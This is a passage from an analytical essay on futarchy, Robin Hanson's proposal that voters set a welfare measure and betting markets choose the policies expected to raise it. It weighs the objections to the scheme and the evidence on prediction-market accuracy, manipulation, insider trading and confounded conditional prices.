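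Setting the weights would keep some arguments about facts in the legislature. Legislators choosing between weights of $10 million and $20 million would want briefings on what safety rules do, so the experts whom futarchy removes from policymaking would return as advisers, along with lobbyists. How much the legislature still argued about facts would depend on how many weights it had to set and how often it reconsidered them.

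Companies and similar organisations should find the separation easier than nations do, because nations have no equivalent of a share or token price. Jeff Strnad, a law professor at Stanford, studies DAOs, decentralised autonomous organisations that govern shared funds through rules run on a blockchain. In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), he tests voting methods by how often they reach the correct answer. He warns that it is controversial to assume a correct answer exists, especially where a decision mixes facts with moral judgments. But for a DAO with an economic purpose, he thinks the right choice is arguably whatever maximises the market price of its tokens, since that price can reflect even the value holders place on participation.

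Cowen has another objection that a better measure would not answer. He values democracy more for letting people express themselves and for maintaining public morale and cohesion than for finding good policies. Hanson discusses expressive voting only as a source of bad policy. He says that people vote to show they are tough or caring, and that if they voted only on values, they would at least express values rather than mistaken beliefs. That may be true, but people might not feel the same loyalty to laws that traders had chosen for them, and neither economist offers evidence on this.

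### When the measure is wrong

If legislators leave something out of the welfare measure or get it wrong, traders will tend to favour policies that raise the measure more than they raise welfare. Suppose one bill would raise real welfare by 0.03 and leave the statistics as accurate as before, so that the published figure also rose by 0.03. A second bill would raise real welfare by only 0.01 but inflate the published figure by a further 0.03, for a total rise of 0.04. Traders who understood both bills perfectly would favour the second, because their contracts pay according to the published figure. A policy that moved parents into paid work could inflate the figure in this way, since GDP includes the childcare that parents buy but excludes the care they give their own children.

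Hanson accepts that futarchy would magnify such errors. He replies that businesses face the same problem when they pay chief executives or salespeople by results, and usually cope with it, and that any government that learns from crude statistics runs the same risk. But a minister who sees a suspicious rise in GDP can ignore it, whereas a market-approved bill becomes law automatically unless something blocks it. The veto market would help only if traders expected the legislature to notice the flaw and correct it within the set delay.

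Hanson worries less about deliberate tampering. Several agencies could collect the data separately, and the median of their figures would be the official one. If two agencies reported 0.60 and 0.61 and a corrupt third reported 0.75, the official figure would be 0.61. To swing a decision, someone would also have to arrange to distort the figure only if the decision went a particular way, and convince wealthy traders of this without alerting the authorities. These are good defences against a dishonest agency, but not against a flaw in the definition, which all the agencies would share.

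Some goals are hard to measure. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect whatever the tests miss, and the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a flat salary can work better. Hanson argues that this result does not apply to futarchy. Teachers respond badly to noisy measures because they dislike risk and because nobody can see how they divide their effort, whereas speculators are nearly indifferent to risk and do no hidden work that affects the outcome. A government could therefore include even very rough measures in its overall measure of welfare. To capture the beauty of city centres, for instance, it could appoint many independent commissions to rank cities around the world and use the median ranking.

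Random errors in such rankings would do little harm, since traders could expect them to cancel out. But a city's planning department, which carries out the policies, chooses where to put its effort, and if its standing depended on the rankings, it would learn what commissioners like. The commissioners would also be applying their own taste, so a panel would be deciding a question of value in place of the voters.

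The measure can also fail in the opposite direction, when legislators use it to enact policies, for example by including a bonus for building one particular road. Hanson would let the measure include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. He wants courts to reject a definition of the measure only if it seems too direct an attempt to enact a policy whose justification depends on other measurable outcomes.

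A legislature might add a heavy penalty for every execution to the welfare measure. Some legislators would support it because they value not killing prisoners, and others because they believe executions do not deter murder, which is a factual question for traders to assess. Many would hold both views. A judge would have to decide whether the penalty rested on the value or the belief, without any evidence in the text of the law. Hanson's fallback, a return to something like ordinary democracy, suggests that the risk is limited, but it also means that the separation would last only as long as legislators and judges wanted it to.

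### Letting traders pick the measure

Peter McCluskey suggested a way to choose a welfare measure without having legislators write the formula, which Hanson describes in a footnote. Legislators would define a large set of imaginary choices between two national outcomes, such as a country with 10 percent more output and one with 500 fewer accidental deaths a year. Private groups would then propose formulas for ranking such outcomes. Later, juries or the legislature would judge a random sample of the choices. A formula that matched their judgments on 88 of 100 choices would have an error rate of 12 percent. Until then, speculators would bet on each formula's error rate, and the official measure at any time would be the formula with the lowest expected rate.

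This asks much less of voters. Few people can say what a death is worth in dollars, but most can read descriptions of two countries and say which they would rather live in, without knowing what policy would produce either. Legislators would also find it harder to sneak support for a particular road into the formula, because a large bonus for that road would make the formula do badly whenever juries didn't care about it.

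In McCluskey's variant, someone must still decide which imaginary choices to include and what their descriptions mention. If no description mentions air quality, a formula can ignore it without scoring worse. Policies designed to exploit a measure also tend to produce odd outcomes that nobody thought to include. The variant changes the division between voting and betting, because speculators would forecast the public's values as well as the effects of policies. The public would still make the final judgment, but only on a sample of choices, and only after the government had used the formula to make laws.

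### Money, reasons and the agenda

Even a perfect measure would not settle whether futarchy is democratic. *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026) summarises the political scientist Robert Dahl's standard, under which a democracy should include everyone affected, give their interests equal consideration, and let them get the relevant information, participate effectively and control the agenda.

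Futarchy could be unusually generous about whose interests count. Hanson suggests that a country might give a weight of 10 percent to the welfare of any person anywhere, and 50 percent to that of allies, possible children, and people likely to immigrate or emigrate. However, foreigners would have no vote on how much their welfare counted.

Participation is harder to defend, because people with more money can place larger bets. Hanson replies that the rich have more influence in every known political system, and that a country that dislikes this can tax them more. In a market, rich people would lose money whenever they traded without better information, so those who kept doing it would not stay rich for long. Selfish rich traders could also bet in favor of a policy that hurts the rich if they expected it to raise national welfare, because a single trader usually has much more effect on their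 own winnings than on policy. This is a reasonable answer for a large market with many traders. It is weaker when one company has far more at stake in the decision than in its bets, though such a company may not be able to manipulate the price for long.

Hanson would also allow a limit on how much each person can bet. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites evidence from Clinton and Huang (2025) that the exchange PredictIt, which had tighter limits than its rivals, kept both its accuracy and a broad range of participants. If that holds elsewhere, a country could reduce the influence of wealth without losing much accuracy, but one exchange is weak evidence for a constitutional rule.

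Access to information seems unequal in existing prediction markets. For *Prediction Laundering*, Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) spent four months studying Polymarket, a large blockchain-based exchange. They observed the site and its online communities, tracked large trades, and interviewed 27 people as they used it. They argue that the single percentage displayed hides who moved it and why. A bet by someone protecting an investment looks the same as a bet by someone who knows something, and a few large accounts can look like a crowd. Technically skilled users could check the underlying data, while the general public saw only the percentage. Because the sample is small, the study is better evidence of how people read prices than of how often wealth distorts them. That evidence is still relevant to futarchy, where citizens would be reading the prices that determine which policies become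 law.

A market price also doesn't show traders' reasons. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that decisions are legitimate to the extent that they emerge from reasoned discussion free of strategic distortion. Prijić-Samaržija's objection to blind trust in experts applies even more strongly to an anonymous market. If a new law closed someone's business, they could look up the two prices behind the law, but no official could tell them why traders expected it to help.

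Hanson sees some advantage in the fact that prices come without explanations. He thinks people enjoy their political illusions, and the news media could leave those illusions alone. His better answer is that traders who have bet as much as they can on a secret will want to publish it, because persuading others moves the price and lets them sell at a profit. Futarchy might therefore produce plenty of public argument. The argument would be partisan and would start only after the best-informed people had placed their bets, but lobbyists are hardly more willing to share what they know.

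Christiano holds that a democratic decision loses its authority if it violates equal political rights, basic liberties or an economic minimum. His theory would therefore require a constitutional ban on such violations, enforced by Hanson's courts. Hanson's welfare penalties would not be enough, because large enough gains could outweigh them.

Polymarket's operators set the agenda by deciding which futures people can bet on. Under futarchy, the filing fee would help determine which proposals reach the market. A poor group with a good idea might find a backer who wanted a share of the reward for a successful proposal. Speculators could also approve a lower fee, but they would judge it by its effect on the welfare measure, so equal access would count only if legislators had included it in that measure.

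Control over goals can be just as narrow. Strnad cites a study which found that fewer than ten token holders or delegates held more than half the voting rights in 17 of 21 DAOs. If such a DAO adopted futarchy and let anyone trade, a handful of people would still choose the goals.

Some defenders think separating votes on goals from judgments of fact would make government more legitimate, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Prediction Worth Testing* makes that case for prediction markets. Someone who shares a candidate's values but rejects their economics now has no good way to vote. Futarchy would let that person vote for the values alone.

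### Unequal votes

Epistocracy starts from the same complaint about ignorant voters but gives the knowledgeable more voting power. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated, and Brennan defends epistocracy in *Against Democracy*. Brennan does not think restricting the ballot to values would help, because bias and partisanship affect people's moral views as much as their factual ones. He adds that many university students cannot grasp the basics of political philosophy even when their grades depend on it. That is weak evidence about voters, who can know what matters to them without being able to pass an exam in political philosophy.

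Christiano objects to extra votes because any standard of competence would be partisan. People with fewer votes would have good reason to think the state cared less about their interests. Futarchy avoids the worst of this because everyone would have an equal vote on the welfare measure, nobody would have to pass a test, and speculators would gain or lose influence according to the results of their bets. But speculators would start with very unequal amounts of money, and the constitution would give that inequality an official role in making law. A citizen too poor to trade could make the same complaint as a citizen with only one vote under Mill's scheme.

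The historical record favours equal votes. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, argues that democracies generally do much better than any self-described epistocracy, and that groups gain when they win the vote. His strongest example is the American South, where literacy tests and poll taxes kept most Black citizens and many poor whites from voting. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that Black southerners lost much of the public funding for their schools after they lost the vote, and that funding recovered fairly soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Brennan could reply that the literacy tests discredit only a corrupt epistocracy, because they were used to exclude Black voters rather than to measure knowledge honestly. But Christiano's point about partisan standards suggests that honest tests would be hard to maintain.

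Futarchy would not take away anyone's vote, but those southern voters got their schools by electing people who could fund them. Under futarchy they would have to get their children's education included in the welfare measure, then rely on traders to find out which policies would improve it.

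## How accurate are markets and forecasting panels?

Relying on traders makes sense only if their prices are at least as accurate as the judgments they would replace. Hanson had few direct comparisons when he made his case in 2007. Election markets had come closer to the result than polls in 451 of 596 cases, a count that *Price as Focal Point* still cites. At Hewlett-Packard, where employees traded on future sales, the markets had beaten the official forecasts in 6 of 8 cases. The Hewlett-Packard result is weak evidence, because a method no better than its rival would do at least that well by chance about one time in seven.

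*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the result than the polls were 74 percent of the time, and its average error on the eve of an election was 1.33 percentage points.

Gelman found such comparisons of polls with markets a little misleading, because a poll is a snapshot, not a forecast. A June poll asks people how they would vote in June, so it can be accurate and still be far from the November result. Traders can allow for anything they expect to fade by then.

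Statistical models that turn polls into probabilities are a fairer comparison for markets. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared the two over the last month of the 2024 US campaign, using trading records that Kalshi supplied. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In the presidential race, Kalshi and three other markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while the three leading poll models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

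The presidential race is weak evidence because it was only one event. Anyone who gave Donald Trump a 60 percent chance every day would have scored 0.16, and would have scored 0.36 if he had lost. Kalshi also beat two of the models across 19 Senate races, which is better evidence. But in 24 House races, where its contracts opened six days before the vote and attracted less than $250,000 in total, Kalshi scored 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 earned by giving every candidate a 50 percent chance. FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 in those races.

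### What a 70-cent price has meant

With larger samples, researchers can test calibration, or whether events priced at 70 cents happen about 70 percent of the time. *The knowability of the future* covers about a million settled contracts from four platforms, on twelve subjects and over periods from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as the prices implied, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). But Avi Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that prices were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

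Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket to measure how calibration varies with the subject and the time left. Le fitted a slope to each group of trades. Raising the odds implied by a price to the power of the slope gives the odds at which such events really happened, so prices are accurate when the slope is 1 and too close to 50 cents when it is higher. For political contracts on Kalshi with a week to a month left, the slope was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and 2.33 to the power of 1.83 is about 4.7, so a 70-cent contract in this group really had about an 83 percent chance.

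The same calculation with some of Le's other slopes gives these chances for a 70-cent contract on Kalshi. The calculation leaves out a separate correction for any general bias towards yes or no.

| Subject | 12 to 24 hours left | One week to one month left | Over a month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 71% | 74% | 81% |
| Finance | 70% | 77% | 73% |
| Weather | 68% | 73% | 76% |

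Prices a day before settlement were nearly right in most subjects, while those set weeks ahead were too close to 50 cents. Political prices were too close to 50 at almost every stage, on both Polymarket and Kalshi. Le estimates that about half the variation between the slopes is noise, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single slope. This pattern may also explain the errors on military conflict, because contracts on wars usually trade well below 50 cents and are therefore overpriced when they are too close to 50.

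Markets can be well calibrated and still give little warning of events. Polymarket advertises that a month before settlement its prices are on the correct side of 50 cents 90.4 percent of the time. But someone who always guessed "no" on its settled yes-or-no markets would have been right 74 percent of the time. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) studied 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened. One day before the first news report, prices correctly predicted only 56 percent of them, compared with all 51 of the central-bank decisions in the study.

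The main difficulty was predicting when events would happen. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, traders saw a 75 percent chance of a strike by the end of the year but only a 20 percent chance of one by the end of February. Both prices may have been reasonable, since governments try to keep the date of an attack secret. Fan and colleagues studied many such contracts and found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen.

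### Panels, play money and AI forecasters

Markets have now been compared with experts as well as polls. The finance researcher Roberto Gómez-Cram and his co-authors found that, one day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets forecast 78 percent of outcomes correctly and Wall Street analysts 62 percent. He describes the result in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* Gelman's objection partly applies here too, because an analyst's published estimate may be weeks old by the day before the announcement.

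Panels of good forecasters are harder to beat. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2016) compared a prediction market with teams of people who stated their probabilities. The two were about equally accurate, and small groups of elite forecasters did better than larger crowds. Superforecasters are people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in forecasting tournaments. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), a report by Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, compares them with Polymarket on 16 races, using forecasts from the day before the election. The superforecasters' Brier score is 0.086 and Polymarket's is 0.101 (lower is better), assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. But the superforecasters had been more confident than Polymarket about Democrats in several races that Democrats won,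 so much of their lead may come from one correct judgment about the national mood.

Traders may not need to risk their own money. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that play-money markets have forecast sport about as well as real-money markets, though real money improved accuracy on some other subjects. Hypermind, whose traders compete for prizes without staking their own money, has settled 1,141 markets since 2014. The company puts its average calibration error at under one percentage point (Servan-Schreiber, 2026, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*). If that holds up, a government could run some of its markets without requiring traders to stake money, which would partly answer the objection that futarchy favours the rich.

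AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly sets ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by about 20 points a question. By summer 2026, their lead was 0.26 points, which could easily be chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Bots also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup that August (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

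ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that gets less reliable every month. The institute has acknowledged this and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

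Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the entrants can see the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 entrants by August 2026 and found that none had clearly beaten that price. Of those with enough settled questions to judge, 442 had done worse than they would have by copying it. This is strong evidence for markets, but it also means the benchmark doesn't show how well AI systems would do on questions without a market. AI systems seem to be weaker on the conditional questions that futarchy depends on. The experts Alexander (2026) consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI systems were still worse at these than top superforecasters.

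Accurate forecasters do not always make money, which complicates Hanson's claim that markets drive out the ignorant. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) report that every AI system lost money on a leaderboard that turns AI forecasts into trades, although several were more accurate than the market. Traders who are less accurate than the market can also expect a profit. If an event has a 60 percent chance and its contract costs 50 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 90 percent is further from the truth than the market but can still expect to profit by buying. Gu and colleagues derive a rule for sizing bets that lets a more accurate forecaster expect a profit if enough other people are trading. Many traders may never learn such a rule, so a loss is only a rough sign that someone's beliefs are wrong.

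### When someone tries to move the price

Under futarchy, companies and lobby groups would have good reason to push prices towards the policy they want. Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that such attempts can make prices more accurate. Suppose the evidence supports a price of 60 cents, and a lobby group buys until the price reaches 75. Anyone who knows this can buy a contract on the opposite outcome for 25 cents when it is worth 40, an expected gain of 15 cents. If the necessary research costs $1,000 and an analyst can buy only 5,000 of these contracts, her expected gain of $750 won't cover it. If the group is willing to bet against her on 20,000 contracts, she can expect to gain $3,000 at the group's expense, which is more than enough to cover the research.

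In their model, traders know that someone may be manipulating the price, but they don't know exactly what price that person wants. They can correct for the manipulator's average effect. The remaining uncertainty acts like careless trading, which makes it more profitable to be well informed.

In laboratory experiments, the effect of manipulation depends on how much money the manipulator has. In an experiment by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter in 2006, some traders earned a bonus for pushing the price up. The other traders allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices stayed as accurate as before. In 2013, Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter gave a single manipulator ample funds and no reason to care about trading losses. The manipulator stopped the market from pooling information and misled people who relied on the prices.

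*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money who always overvalues the contract by 10 cents. The whale needed about 40 percent of the money in the market to distort the price noticeably. The price settles where the whale's purchases equal everyone else's sales, so the error is the whale's share of the money times its overvaluation. With 40 percent of the money, the error is 0.4 × 10, or 4 cents. In the earlier tariff example, a gap of 0.04 was enough to pass the bill.

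The other traders profited at the whale's expense, as Hanson and Oprea would expect. But the error could last longer when these traders treated the market price as evidence, and the price swung back and forth when they relied on it completely. Each simulated trader had a fixed level of expertise, so the model could test how well existing traders resist manipulation, but not whether a manipulator would attract new research, which is also part of Hanson and Oprea's argument.

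Correcting a price also depends on informed people noticing the error. *Crowds Believe in You* cites evidence from Manifold, a play-money site, that trades placed at random could shift a price for weeks. The shifts were bigger in markets with fewer traders. A lobby group trying to manipulate prices would therefore do best to concentrate on obscure bills.

Large bets are not always manipulation. In 2024 a French trader bet about $45 million on Trump through Polymarket, briefly raising Trump's odds. According to Crane and Strumpf, the economist Rajiv Sethi first suggested that someone was manipulating the market, but withdrew the suggestion once the trader's identity and motive became known.

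### Traders who already know

Market prices seem to be accurate mainly because of a few well-informed traders. The Jerusalem Post reports that Gómez-Cram and his co-authors studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that about 3 percent of traders accounted for most of the movement towards correct prices. Some of these traders may be skilled analysts, but others may have known the outcome in advance.

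Several such cases came to light in 2026. In the hours before the strike on Iran, six new accounts earned about $1.2 million, mostly by betting on a strike by 28 February. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) cites criminal charges against a US soldier accused of using classified information to bet, and the futures regulator's first insider-trading action over a prediction market. OpenAI fired an employee for trading on prediction markets, according to Asterisk (2026). A White House teleprompter operator made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on what the president would say.

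The teleprompter case helped to sour the economist Justin Wolfers, one of the field's best-known supporters, on prediction markets. He had co-written *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* and argued for freeing the markets from unnecessary restrictions. In *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026), he still accepts that market odds beat the polls, but he regrets that sports betting has taken the markets over, often doing great harm to compulsive gamblers and their families. He also warns that anyone making a bet could be betting against a teleprompter operator, and that a market can stop working once people realise this.

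The opposing argument is that an insider who buys at 20 cents because a strike is coming moves the price towards the truth. If insiders could not trade, their information might stay hidden. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites a related result by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, that some traders must earn money from knowing more than others. If prices always reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to do so.

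This argument is much stronger for research than for leaks. An analyst who works out what a tariff would do adds information that the public might never have learned. The accounts that bet on the Iran strike revealed at most what everyone would know within hours. Fan and colleagues found that, once they controlled for the current price, no group of accounts helped predict whether an event would happen within days. A country would have to weigh this small benefit against the danger of revealing military plans and the loss of honest traders who don't want to bet against insiders.

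An insider may also be able to change the outcome. The teleprompter operator controlled the words on the screen, though nobody has shown that he altered a speech to win a bet. Under futarchy, an official could bet that welfare would fall under a new policy and then carry out the policy badly. One official could rarely shift a nation's welfare enough to profit, but narrower measures, such as the performance of a single agency, would be easier to sabotage. The people running a policy should therefore probably not be allowed to bet on it in secret.

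### Rare and distant questions

Most of these records come from questions that settle within months, while a national welfare measure might take twenty years. Maresca gives the example of a trader who can buy a contract for 50 cents and believes it has a 60 percent chance of paying $1. That is an excellent bet if the contract settles tomorrow, but if it settles in five years, the expected gain of 20 percent is less than the return on a safe bond paying 4 percent a year.

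Delay also pushes prices towards 50 cents. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of happening within ten years, and its contract costs 5 cents. To correct the price, a trader must spend 95 cents on the opposite contract, which pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen and so is worth 99 cents. The expected gain is about 4 percent over the decade, so hardly anyone would bother, and the price would stay five times too high. In 2013, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found this kind of bias in more than 500,000 trades on the exchange Intrade. Maresca puts it at between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points.

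Paying interest on staked money removes much of the problem. Kalshi began doing this in 2024 and Polymarket in 2025, and Hanson's plan for bets in index fund shares would have a similar effect. Too few long contracts have settled since then to measure the result, so Maresca simulated markets with AI traders. Extending a contract from four days to two years added a bias of only 0.72 percentage points, and paying interest removed about 83 percent of the loss of accuracy. But AI traders may be more rational than people, and two years is a short time for a policy. Interest also would not do much for the 5-cent contract, because the trader would gain about an extra 0.4 percent a year in return for a small risk of losing everything.

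Distant questions may also struggle to attract traders. Lux and Sapozhnikov (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowds*, put trading on prediction markets at nearly $64 billion in 2025 and on course for $325 billion in 2026, but little of it is on questions that would help a government. A writer in *Asterisk* who runs an AI forecasting company found 6,797 potentially useful markets among about 194,000. Of those that lasted at least 90 days, the ones with more trading tended to be more accurate. Shorter markets showed no clear relationship, so trading volume seems to matter most for the long-running questions that have the most trouble attracting traders.

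Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 averaged about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders saw a 3 percent chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December 2021, and cases did. One such miss proves little, because events with a 3 percent chance should sometimes happen. Only a long series of similar forecasts could show whether the prices were too low.

For rare disasters, that series may never exist. If twenty independent disasters each have a 1 percent chance of happening, there is an 82 percent chance that none will. If each has a 3 percent chance, there is still a 54 percent chance that none will. Seeing none of the twenty happen would therefore do little to show which estimate was right, even though one is three times the other. Large samples of ordinary contracts don't show how accurate markets are on rare disasters either. Le left out every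 trade below 5 cents or above 95, because tiny price changes distort the results there, and most contracts on rare disasters would trade at those prices.

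## Do conditional prices show what a policy would cause?

Conditional market prices could be a bad guide to policy even if traders' predictions of welfare under each adopted policy were about right on average, because the circumstances that lead a government to adopt a policy may also affect welfare.

Statisticians write P(A|B) for the chance of an outcome A among the cases where B happens. They write P(A|do(B)) for the chance of A if someone makes B happen, whatever the circumstances. People with high levels of vitamin D are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D helps a little at most. Someone deciding whether to take it needs P(A|do(B)), but the 56 percent figure compares values of P(A|B). Conditional contracts also pay according to P(A|B).

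In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, each board is deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Eighty companies are healthy, and twenty have losses that only their boards know about. Dismissal would add $5 to the share price at any of them. Boards of the troubled companies are quicker to act, so they dismiss 12 of their 20 chief executives, while boards of the healthy companies dismiss 8 of their 80.

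| | Chief executive dismissed | Chief executive kept |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy companies | 8, with shares at $105 | 72, with shares at $100 |
| Troubled companies | 12, with shares at $65 | 8, with shares at $60 |
| Average, which conditional prices estimate | $81 | $96 |
| Average if all 100 boards did the same thing | $97 | $92 |

Traders who know these figures, but not which companies are in trouble, would value a company's shares at $81 if the board dismisses the chief executive and $96 if it doesn't. Both prices are correct forecasts. But a board that mistook the $15 difference for the effect of dismissal would keep someone who is costing shareholders $5 a share.

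Making the decision before the outcome is measured rules out reverse causation, but the two can still have a common cause. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, considers a bet on a company's share price in two years' time that counts only if the company dismisses its chief executive within a month. A later fall in the share price can't cause the dismissal, but a new owner who hates the chief executive and plans to wreck the company could cause both.

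Dynomight also discusses a play-money market from 2022. Its prices implied an 18 percent chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and a 5.4 percent chance if it didn't. Traders may have feared that NATO and Russian planes would clash. Or they may have thought that declaring the zone would show that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than expected, and so likely to take other risks. Dynomight thought the fear of a clash was probably the explanation, but the prices fit either one. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), which states the problem more generally, has a similar example in which Kim Jong-Un's hold on power affects both whom Americans elect and whether they suffer a nuclear attack.

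People draw the same kind of inference from ordinary prices. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) estimates that Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, was reducing his party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. The method compares how two prices move. If news raises a candidate's chance of dropping out by 20 points and the party's chance of winning by 2 points, dropping out seems to raise the party's chance by 2/20, or 10 points. The post states its assumption that the news affected the race mainly by making Platner more likely to leave. If the news also hurt the party directly, the estimate would be too low.

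### Hanson's two remedies

Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias and listed it in the slides for *Conditional Markets*, a 2002 talk. The bias can arise only if traders set a price before relevant information comes out, and someone then uses that information to make the decision.

In 2006 he proposed two remedies. One is to allow trading by people who know what the decision-maker knows. At a troubled company, directors would sell shares in both markets until the prices fell to about $65 with a dismissal and $60 without. At a healthy company, they would buy until the prices reached $105 and $100. In both cases the prices would differ by $5, which is what the dismissal is worth. The drawback, as with other insider trading, is that outsiders might stop trading.

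The other remedy is to announce a decision just before making it, so that traders need not fear it will depend on something they don't know yet. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson also recommends letting the market decide directly, using prices over a short period that everyone knows about. Traders could then infer nothing about hidden losses from a dismissal. They would assume a 20 percent chance of trouble either way, and the prices would be $97 and $92, as in the last row of the table.

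Hanson's older standard required a price gap to last for two consecutive weeks, and news could arrive during that time. A shorter period would reduce that risk but make the price cheaper to manipulate.

Hanson thinks the bias would rarely change which option the market favours. He imagines a graph whose axes are the value of a company's shares with and without its chief executive. Traders know only that the true point lies somewhere in an oval on this graph, while the board knows the exact point and chooses accordingly. For one oval, designed as a worst case, the traders' information favours dismissal but the conditional prices favour keeping the chief executive. He drew many others to show that this is unusual. The drawings cannot show how often real boards know things that traders don't, or which ovals resemble real decisions.

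### Two coins

Dynomight argues that putting the market in charge would not solve the problem. In one of the 2022 examples, the blogger Scott Alexander had suggested using a market to predict whether he would reinstate banned commenters if he read their appeals. Suppose he read only appeals priced above 25 percent, and a trader thinks an appeal priced at 30 percent should be at 20 percent. If she is right, other traders will probably come to agree and the price will fall below 25 percent. Alexander then won't read the appeal, and she will just get her money back. If she is wrong, the price will probably stay up and her bet will count. She therefore has little reason to bet, so the price stays too high.

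In 2025, Dynomight made the point with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 percent chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin whose contracts have the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Someone who had to choose now would prefer coin A, which is one percentage point more likely to land heads.

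Suppose that everyone will learn the truth about coin B before the markets close. If it always lands heads, its price will rise to nearly $1, the organiser will flip it, and the holders will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip coin A, and anyone who bought coin B will get a refund. Buyers of coin B can hardly lose, so they will pay almost $1 for it even though its chance of heads is 59 percent.

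Bolton Bailey tested this with real markets, revealing the truth about coin B 24 hours before the markets closed. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes, traders bid coin B far above coin A even though they knew coin A was more likely to land heads, but the prices were right by the close. The early price of coin B therefore misleads only someone who acts on it early. Under these rules, an organiser who acts only on closing prices has a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or 83.6 percent, chance of heads, compared with 60 percent for someone who picks coin A at the start.

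Dynomight then changed the rules so that the distortion could last until the markets closed. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the organiser closes the markets immediately. If it is 2, the organiser reveals the truth about coin B. Any other number has no effect. The markets are therefore as likely to close before the truth comes out as after.

The fair price of coin B is its expected payment divided by the chance that the bet counts. Suppose coin B is ahead. If the markets close first, the bet counts and pays an average of 59 cents. If the truth comes out first, the bet has a 59 percent chance of counting and paying $1, and otherwise the buyer gets a refund. The expected payment is 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.59, and the chance that the bet counts is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, so the price is 74 cents. At that price coin B is ahead of coin A, as supposed, and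 if the markets close before the truth comes out, the organiser flips the wrong coin.

The loss here is only one percentage point, but it could be much larger. If coin B had only a 45 percent chance of always landing heads, the same calculation would give 0.45 / 0.725, or 62 cents, still above coin A's 60 cents. The organiser could then choose a 45 percent chance over a 60 percent one.

Hanson accepts that both sets of rules produce badly biased prices. He points out that both contain his three steps, and advises against running markets that way. If an organisation doesn't know when it will have to decide, it could hold a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option. When the truth about coin B is sure to come out, waiting offers an 83.6 percent chance of heads, so traders would price waiting highest. This solves the problem in principle, but it would spread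 traders across many short markets, and a crisis can force a government to decide at an unscheduled time.

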